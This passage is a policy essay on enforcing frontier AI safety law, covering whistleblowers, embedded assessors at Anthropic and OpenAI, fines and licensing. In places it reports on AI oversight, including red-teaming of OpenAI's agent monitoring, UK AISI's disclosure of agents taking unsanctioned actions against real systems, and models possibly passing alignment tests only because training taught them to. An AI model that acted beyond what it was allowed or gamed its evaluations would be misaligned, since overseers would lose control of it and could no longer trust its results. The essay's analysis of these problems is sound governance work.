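Employees may know that a manager cut a test short or overruled the safety team, even if no document records it. They can tell the company's board, a regulator or the press, though only the regulator can impose a penalty.

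*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the governor requested, recommended whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. SB 53 includes whistleblower protection and incident reporting but does not require outside evaluation.

The law's special protection covers only the employees responsible for these risks. They may report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If one of them instead reports through a large developer's anonymous internal channel, the company must update that person monthly on the investigation.

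An engineer on another team has to rely mainly on California's general labour law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. But much of what might worry that engineer is legal, because SB 53 has few requirements.

Legal protection may not be enough to get employees to speak up. OpenAI fired three safety employees in 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the stated reason was inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. The dismissals may have been justified, but they could still make other employees more cautious with outsiders.

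### Outside researchers and government evaluators

Researchers without special access can test released models and compare a company's documents with one another, as the Midas Project did. They can't see how a company trained a model or how its staff use unreleased ones. They can publish what they find, but only a regulator or a court can make the company respond.

Even invited researchers may not have enough time. OpenAI let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had only six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

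A later test showed why even an honest company's self-reports can be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tested how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes.) OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run of its most capable models.

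Unrecorded conduct is a problem for every channel. Suppose a violation leaves good records, and a self-report, an employee, an outside researcher and an assessor inside the company have a 30%, 20%, 5% and 40% chance of exposing it, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.6)

or about 68%. If a quarter of violations leave no records and none of the four channels finds those, the overall chance falls to 51%. Adding a fifth channel that uses the same records would not help with the missing quarter.

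Government evaluators can find problems in their own tests without waiting for a developer to report them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. But the British government set up the institute as a research body, not a regulator.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* covers eleven evaluation bodies, of which only the EU's can act on its findings. The others could warn the developer of a dangerous model, and perhaps the public, but could not order the developer to fix it. Only 22% of the provisions the study found are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions it covers outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The study is limited to twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, so it leaves out the United States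 and China. Its data date from 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission gained its full powers.

### Assessors inside the companies

Assessors who work inside a developer are the closest equivalent to nuclear power's resident inspectors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a limited trial of this, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic and OpenAI later promised outsiders "employee-like access", after the Hugging Face break-in.

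In October 2026, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have; no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
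| **METR at OpenAI** | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, logs and monitoring records from that run | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Six people spend four months checking whether models work against their developer | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
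| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Analyse models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | "Deep access" to models and systems | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses |

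METR has better terms at Anthropic than any of the four assessors has at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. A safety researcher quoted by Boise State Public Radio said that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

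Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

The assessors' tasks matter as much as their access. As thezvi points out, none of the OpenAI assessments is mainly meant to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check would be the most useful one for a regulator enforcing SB 53, because the law requires a large developer to follow its framework. An assessor could learn a lot about how a model behaves without finding out whether OpenAI ran the tests it promised.

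OpenAI can also limit how assessors use what employees tell them. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the restrictions on its work as essential. Such a disclosure at least lets readers know that information is missing.

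*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. Some delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but less so for a broken promise. A regulator would want to hear about either one immediately.

Money threatens the independence of outside evaluators less than one might expect. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

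Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR discloses, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR has published some unwelcome ones. But METR does have less authority than nuclear inspectors. A nuclear plant operator can't dismiss the state's resident inspectors over a report it dislikes, while an AI developer can decline to renew an assessor's agreement.

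### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic shows how much a capable outsider can find out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its claims included "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and "Threat modeling is sufficient".

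In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

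A regulator could easily misread the first part of that verdict. If the risk is low because the model's capability is low, the verdict is less reassuring for each more capable model, even if Anthropic's safety work remains just as good.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR had employee-like access. Even so, after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

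METR had much more data for two further reports in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. So a specialist organisation with extensive private data could not say for certain whether a company had crossed its own threshold, and an official reading only the published report would have very little chance of doing so.

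Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. He may be right about publication, but his argument doesn't apply to sharing the details with a regulator that can keep them secret.

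### Easy rules and hard rules

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly verify, and researchers have no agreed way to assess whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to. If Cotra is right, access alone will not make every rule enforceable.

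| Requirement | What would reveal a breach | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | A missing document | Anyone |
| Report an incident within 15 days of discovering it | Messages showing when staff first knew | Employees, or an outsider who can read internal messages |
| Run the tests that the framework promises | Test logs and their dates | Employees, or an outsider with access to the logs |
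| Have adequate safeguards | Technical evidence that experts may interpret differently | Specialists with deep access, and they may disagree |

Suppose a regulator has 100 staff days a year. It could use them for 100 one-day checks of whether documents were published on time, and find 20 missing. Or it could use them all to investigate one developer's safeguards, with a 40% chance of finding them inadequate and then a 50% chance of proving it in court. Suppose also that correcting a missing document prevents $100,000 of expected harm, while correcting inadequate safeguards prevents $200m. The document checks would produce 20 penalties and prevent $2m of harm, while the investigation would produce 0.2 penalties and prevent $40m of harm on average.

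An agency that has to show results every year will be tempted to pursue missing documents rather than poor safeguards, even if its officials are diligent and independent. A missing document is a clear violation, while a case about safeguards could take years and fail. New York's daily penalty for missing disclosures makes the document cases even easier. Developers would then learn to file on time, but would have no new reason to spend more on safeguards.

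Companies that write their own rules can add to the problem by promising only what is easy to keep. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who complains that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Both could be right, because a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has good reason to make only modest binding promises, even if it intends to do more.

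Regulators can make some hard-to-check rules easier to check by specifying the evidence required. Checking compliance with "monitor your agents adequately" takes expert judgement, while an inspector with access to the logs could check "monitor every reinforcement learning run" fairly quickly. An inspector checking the specific rule would have found the gap that METR found at OpenAI, but would not have learned whether the monitoring works. Two specialists with deep access spent three weeks testing that.

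## How many rules and which sanctions suit frontier AI

Ayres and Braithwaite developed the enforcement pyramid from studies of mines, drug companies and nursing homes, where a regulator can usually risk answering a first offence with a warning. Frontier AI developers share some of the features that make this approach work. But a warning after the first offence could come too late, and the fines in California's law are tiny compared with what the largest developers earn.

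### Does escalation suit AI developers?

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms at the frontier. A regulator could know each of them well, and each firm would hear how the regulator treated the others. The firms also deal with the state often, since California normally expects a summary of internal risks every three months. With the usual payoffs in the tit-for-tat game, a firm has to value the next round at least two thirds as much as the current one for cooperation to be worthwhile. A developer that values next year's money at 90% of this year's values next quarter's at about 97%, well above that threshold.

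A race between developers can undo this. Suppose the same firm thinks there is a one-in-three chance each quarter that some company will gain a decisive lead, after which a regulator's goodwill would be worth nothing. The figure then falls to about 65%, and the firm does better by cheating now.

Competition also makes waiting expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9bn in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6bn of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100bn a year, and Anthropic owes most of it whether or not its newest model is on sale. A company in this position gains a lot if it can keep selling a model while arguing with a regulator about it.

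Developers care about their reputations because they sell to large businesses and need investors, but official censure may do them little commercial harm. In March 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it pressed for limits on the Pentagon's use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (Small, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue was then about $19bn. By the end of October it was about $81bn. Many customers may have sided with Anthropic, so a finding that it had been careless with a dangerous model might hurt it more.

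Irreversible harm is the hardest problem for escalating sanctions. Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI could cause such harm, although experts disagree about how likely it is. Baldwin and Black objected that tit-for-tat responds only after a first breach. That is too late if the breach lets someone steal a dangerous model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that supervision after the fact fails to manage risk when AI acts autonomously. The company using an agent often can't foresee what the agent will do, and the people who know its weaknesses may work for another company further up the supply chain.

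A large enough fine could in theory replace early intervention. Suppose a breach creates a 1% chance of $100bn in damage, so the expected harm is $1bn. If officials detect one breach in ten, the fine would have to be $10bn for the company to take all of that harm into account. California's maximum fine is $1m per violation. The EU's cap is 3% of turnover, so only a company with a turnover of at least $333bn could be fined $10bn. For breaches of this kind, a regulator can safely start with persuasion only if the company has to stop the dangerous activity during the talks.

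Regulators also know less than the firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect attention and technical competence to remain scarce in government even with unlimited funding. An official who can't tell whether a safeguard works will struggle to judge whether a developer has started to cooperate, and so won't know when to move back down the pyramid.

Governments may also hesitate to use their strongest sanctions on firms they depend on. Before the AI Act had fully come into force, the European Commission announced that it would revise the Act, and The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* reports that commentators saw American pressure behind the decision. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later regulation changed the timetable for several duties on high-risk AI systems. Those duties are separate from the ones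 on frontier models, but a government that gives way on a timetable may well hesitate to withdraw a model that its own hospitals and companies use.

The American government has been much less hesitant. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53, writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". This and Hegseth's decision suggest that governments can be willing to use drastic sanctions on leading developers. But Hegseth's decision followed a dispute over military use, and a developer can't look up unspecified criteria. Escalating sanctions works only if a firm knows what will trigger a sanction and what will end it.

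### What the fines deter

SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1m, which is 0.2% of $500m, the annual revenue at which its heavier duties begin. The EU AI Act's maximum is 3% of turnover, or €300m for a company with a turnover of €10bn. If officials detect and punish one breach in ten, the expected penalties are $0.1m and €30m. A company that cares only about money will therefore break SB 53 whenever it gains more than $0.1m by doing so, and the AI Act whenever it gains more than €30m.

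These sums are small for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3bn a week, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). By the end of October, its annual rate was $81bn, or nearly $1.6bn a week. OpenAI's annual rate was near $50bn, or nearly $1bn a week, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Even at its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in $1m every eight minutes and €300m in less than two days.

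A company gains less than a week's revenue by releasing a model a week early, because its older models would have kept selling anyway. If the new model raises revenue by 5%, releasing it a week early brings in about $65m more. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing, so if computing costs rise in step with sales, about $27m of that is left after computing costs.

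If a company could gain $27m by skipping a week of promised tests, SB 53's fine for a single violation could not deter it, even if the state were certain to find out. A €300m fine could deter it if the Commission detected a little under 10% of such breaches. For a month's head start, which would be worth more than four times as much, the Commission would have to detect over 30%.

The EU's cap on fines is also weaker for fast-growing companies, because it depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, so its 2025 revenue was less than $5.6bn. A fine on Anthropic in 2026 could not exceed about $168m, less than its average daily revenue in that quarter.

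The size of the penalty depends on what California's courts would count as one violation. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, lists the failures that carry a penalty: not publishing or sending a required document, making a forbidden statement, not reporting an incident, and not following the company's own framework. SB 53 doesn't specify whether skipping the same test on ten models is one failure or ten. If it is ten, the maximum penalty rises to $10m and the expected penalty, at a 10% chance of detection, rises to $1m. At the same chance of detection, it would take 270 violations for the expected penalty to match a gain of $27m.

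A court might find that many violations in a breach that lasts for months, if it counted each day separately. The company would then also have a reason to stop. But a decision to release a model without a promised test may count as only one violation, however dangerous the model is.

Before passing SB 53, legislators cut its maximum penalty from $10m to $1m, according to the California Assembly. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed fines for a first violation of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $1bn of computing to train, the maximum fines would have been $100m and $300m. Such fines grow with the size of the project, so legislators don't have to keep raising them as companies spend more.

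These figures leave out lawsuits and lost customers, which may well deter a developer more than a $1m fine does.

### Which sanctions are missing

| Response | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and persuasion | No agency has this task under SB 53 | AI Office, using the code of practice |
| Demand for information | Attorney general's subpoena, under general powers | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |
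| Order to fix a problem | **Missing from SB 53**; a judge can give one under older laws | Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk |
| Small fine | Up to $1m per violation | Available |
| Large fine | **Missing from SB 53**, unless a court counts many violations; possible under consumer law | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Restricting or withdrawing a model | **Missing from SB 53** | Available |
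| Emergency halt to training or internal use | **Missing** | **Missing or disputed**, because of the research exemption |
| Loss of a licence | **Missing**, since developers need no licence | **Missing**, for the same reason |

California's pyramid of sanctions has gaps. If a fine of up to $1m under SB 53 doesn't change a developer's conduct, the attorney general's next step is a lawsuit under laws written for other purposes, which could take years. SB 53 gives no official the power to order a company to repeat a test or improve its monitoring by a set date.

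The EU has most of the steps, but there is a large gap near the top. Withdrawing a model would punish its users as well as the company, so developers may doubt that the Commission would ever do it. The power to restrict a model could fill the gap if the Commission used it narrowly, for example to bar new customers or to stop the model's agents from acting on outside computer systems. The Commission could also delay the next release until the developer had finished the tests it skipped. On the assumptions used above, each week's delay would cost Anthropic about $27m, while users would keep the models they already have.

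ARI proposes a federal law that would supply several of the missing steps. Government examiners would check each developer's safety practices, and named senior officials could order a company to halt development, internal use or release. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so an order could have shortened it only if officials had learned of it almost immediately. The court's role matters because the government might be tempted to use a halt order against a company it dislikes for other reasons.

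Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a different top sanction, denying a non-compliant company the advanced chips it needs to train new models. This may be easier to use than withdrawal because customers could keep the existing models. But it would still set back one of the country's leading AI companies, and a developer that already had enough chips for its next model could ignore the threat for a while.

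### Safety frameworks without state approval

SB 53's safety frameworks are a form of enforced self-regulation, but the state doesn't approve them, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. Some of those changes may have been sensible corrections, but nobody outside the companies had the power to reject the others.

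ARI's proposal would add state approval. Accredited private firms might eventually check whether a developer follows its framework, but ARI would always have the government judge whether the framework is good enough, because that judgment amounts to a decision about how much risk the public should bear.

The government would also set minimum standards and could never accept a lower safety margin than in the previous cycle. This would stop companies from backsliding, but it would also make a mistaken early standard hard to remove, although the whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

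Even with approval, fines make companies cautious about what they promise. A legislature could deal with this by fining companies only for falling below the approved minimum and treating any further promises as public statements that must be honest. A developer could then announce an ambitious new test and later replace it without risking a fine, as long as it disclosed the change.

### Transparency first, or principles first?

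Bommasani and colleagues argue for starting with transparency, though their report does not endorse any particular bill. They argue that governments know too little about frontier AI to prescribe good safeguards, so they should first protect whistleblowers, collect reports of incidents and require companies to publish what they do. Under this approach, which the report calls "trust but verify", officials can base later rules on evidence.

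SB 53 includes some provisions for such learning. According to the bill's text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of reported incidents every year from January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. If California appointed an inspector, that person could later compare the published and full versions.

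The obvious objection is that a company can be open about taking a reckless risk. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that early policy choices are hard to reverse, as the history of the internet shows. That is a reason to write the first law carefully, but also a reason not to put off deciding what safeguards are adequate, because companies will build their businesses around whatever that law leaves out.

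Schuett and colleagues would first regulate developers' conduct through broad principles, such as a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers follow these principles, and governments would urgently build expertise. Officials would turn the principles into rules as they learned what works. Legislators have been slow to adopt all of these proposals. The EU has broad duties to assess and reduce risk, and an office whose effectiveness is not yet established. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep risk at an acceptable level.

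Some of the assumptions that Schuett and colleagues listed behind their advice have held up better than others since 2024. They assumed that developers could cope with legal uncertainty, which is even more plausible for companies that take in about $1bn a week. They also thought regulators could judge a company's safety practices more easily than they could write detailed rules. That is now more doubtful, because METR couldn't say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own warning thresholds, even with extensive private data.

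They were probably right that requirements should become specific at different speeds. They thought governments could already be specific about what developers must report, somewhat specific about security, and only general about how to test models. The laws have roughly followed this pattern, with exact deadlines for reporting incidents and little detail on testing. By late 2026 a legislator could add a few specific safety rules, such as requiring developers to monitor every reinforcement learning run. Nuclear regulation in the United States developed in the opposite direction, from concrete rules by the government's own experts towards principles.

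Early detailed rules can easily address the wrong danger. In The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. They want regulators to keep revising rules as they learn, but warn that rules are often so hard to agree on that nobody reopens them. A plan to write detailed rules later therefore needs someone with the power to write them, which New York's new office has and California's attorney general lacks.

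### Duties on companies, bans and licences

Ball and Ramakrishnan focus more on whom the rules bind than on what they require. They would regulate any company that spends more than, for example, $1bn a year on AI research and development, instead of any model above a computing threshold. Such a threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Computing is also hard to count. Officials would have to decide whether to include the computing used to generate a model's training data, or used in a training run that failed and had to be restarted.

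Some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. A company might let a spy steal a secret training method, or abolish its safety board. A duty on the company can cover these dangers, and officials then don't have to argue about what counts as a new model. If five developers each release twelve new or changed models a year, requiring a report for each release produces 60 reports, while requiring one from each company every quarter produces 20.

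A company could try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have ways to deal with this, and that it would be easy to notice among so few firms. They give more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from smaller companies, and admit they have no very good answer to it. Their proposal leaves the number of rules open and is compatible with anything from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power.

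A legislature could instead adopt a few absolute prohibitions, the option closest to what Descartes recommended. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) wants an international ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and treats weaker rules as a stopgap. Such a ban is attractive because officials would have only one thing to look for and it would apply before the harm occurs.

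But a ban is clear only if it clearly defines what it forbids. "Do not build a dangerous model" is a principle rather than a rule, because experts can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and its abilities are hardest to judge during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a finding of danger brings regulation, companies will have a reason not to look for danger. A ban on training above a certain amount of computing is easier to check, but the limit would need frequent revision as methods improve. A narrow ban might work better, such as one on testing an agent's hacking skills on any system with a route to the public internet. That ban would have covered the incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would do nothing about dangers that nobody has yet seen.

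Licensing would deal with irreversible harm most directly. Belfield describes how it could develop in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need permission both to train and to release a model. Auditors could look for secret runs by checking data centres, which are too large to hide easily. One proposal would send coded challenges to random chips, since a chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run.

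Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, each once or twice a year, so the regulator would receive perhaps 5 to 20 applications a year. Each would be very difficult to judge, and the regulator might refuse a safe model, depriving people of its benefits, or approve a dangerous one, giving it official backing. Belfield also assumed that frontier models would continue to need enormous amounts of computing, and admitted that better algorithms would weaken the case. The administration's reported practice of blocking releases has some of the effects of licensing, but developers can't prepare applications without knowing the criteria.

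### How many rules could a small office enforce?

With so few developers, the number of rules matters less than the expert time each requirement takes. Two specialists needed three weeks to test OpenAI's monitoring, or about 30 working days. Suppose that judging whether a developer has met one broad principle takes 60 days a year, including the dispute that follows, and that checking its records against one specific rule takes two. An office with ten specialists has about 2,000 working days a year. For five developers, it could enforce six principles and twenty rules:

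5 × (6 × 60 + 20 × 2) = 2,000

Another twenty rules of the same kind would take 200 days, while a single extra principle would take 300. The maxim is therefore better advice about principles than about rules that an inspector can check from a company's records. The office could enforce a fairly long list of such rules if it could see the records. The calculation also depends on the government being able to hire ten people who can do this work, but developers want the same people and can pay them more.

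### When a weak rule makes developers careless

Legislators can also regulate the businesses that adapt a general model for a particular use, such as screening patients. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a weak rule that applies only to these businesses can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, a developer builds a model with safety *a*, at a cost of *a*². A specialist business then raises its safety to *b*, at a cost of (*b* − *a*)². Safer products sell better, so the product earns *b*. If the two companies split the revenue equally, their profits are

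developer: *b*/2 − *a*²

specialist: *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)²

With no regulation, the developer and the specialist each contribute 0.25, and the product's safety is 0.5. If the law requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will do all the work needed to comply and still make a tiny profit.

| Rule | Developer's safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
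|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker rule can do more damage. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop spending on safety. If the law requires 0.38, the product's safety level is 0.38, about a quarter lower than with no law. Below 0.375, the developer is better off continuing its own safety effort, so the rule has no effect.

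Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever a developer and a specialist both get some of the revenue, some minimum safety standard just below the unregulated level reduces safety. They also simulated a developer that supplied three specialists and cared about both performance and safety. Regulating only the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

Regulating both companies does much better, as the last row of the table shows. Each would gain if both spent more on safety, but neither can trust the other to do so. A rule that binds both solves this problem, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

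The model assumes that customers will pay for safety. They may pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but they have little reason to pay for a lower chance that somebody else uses the same AI model to build a weapon. If a developer already spends nothing to reduce that danger, a rule on specialists can't make it spend less. The model also leaves out competition between developers.

The result depends on how strict the rule is and whom it binds, not on how many rules there are. It also depends on reliable enforcement, because the model assumes penalties severe enough that nobody breaks the rule. If specialists could ignore the rule, the developer couldn't count on them to make up for its own neglect. A legislature that regulates the users of AI and enforces its rules well therefore has more reason to set a minimum standard for developers too.
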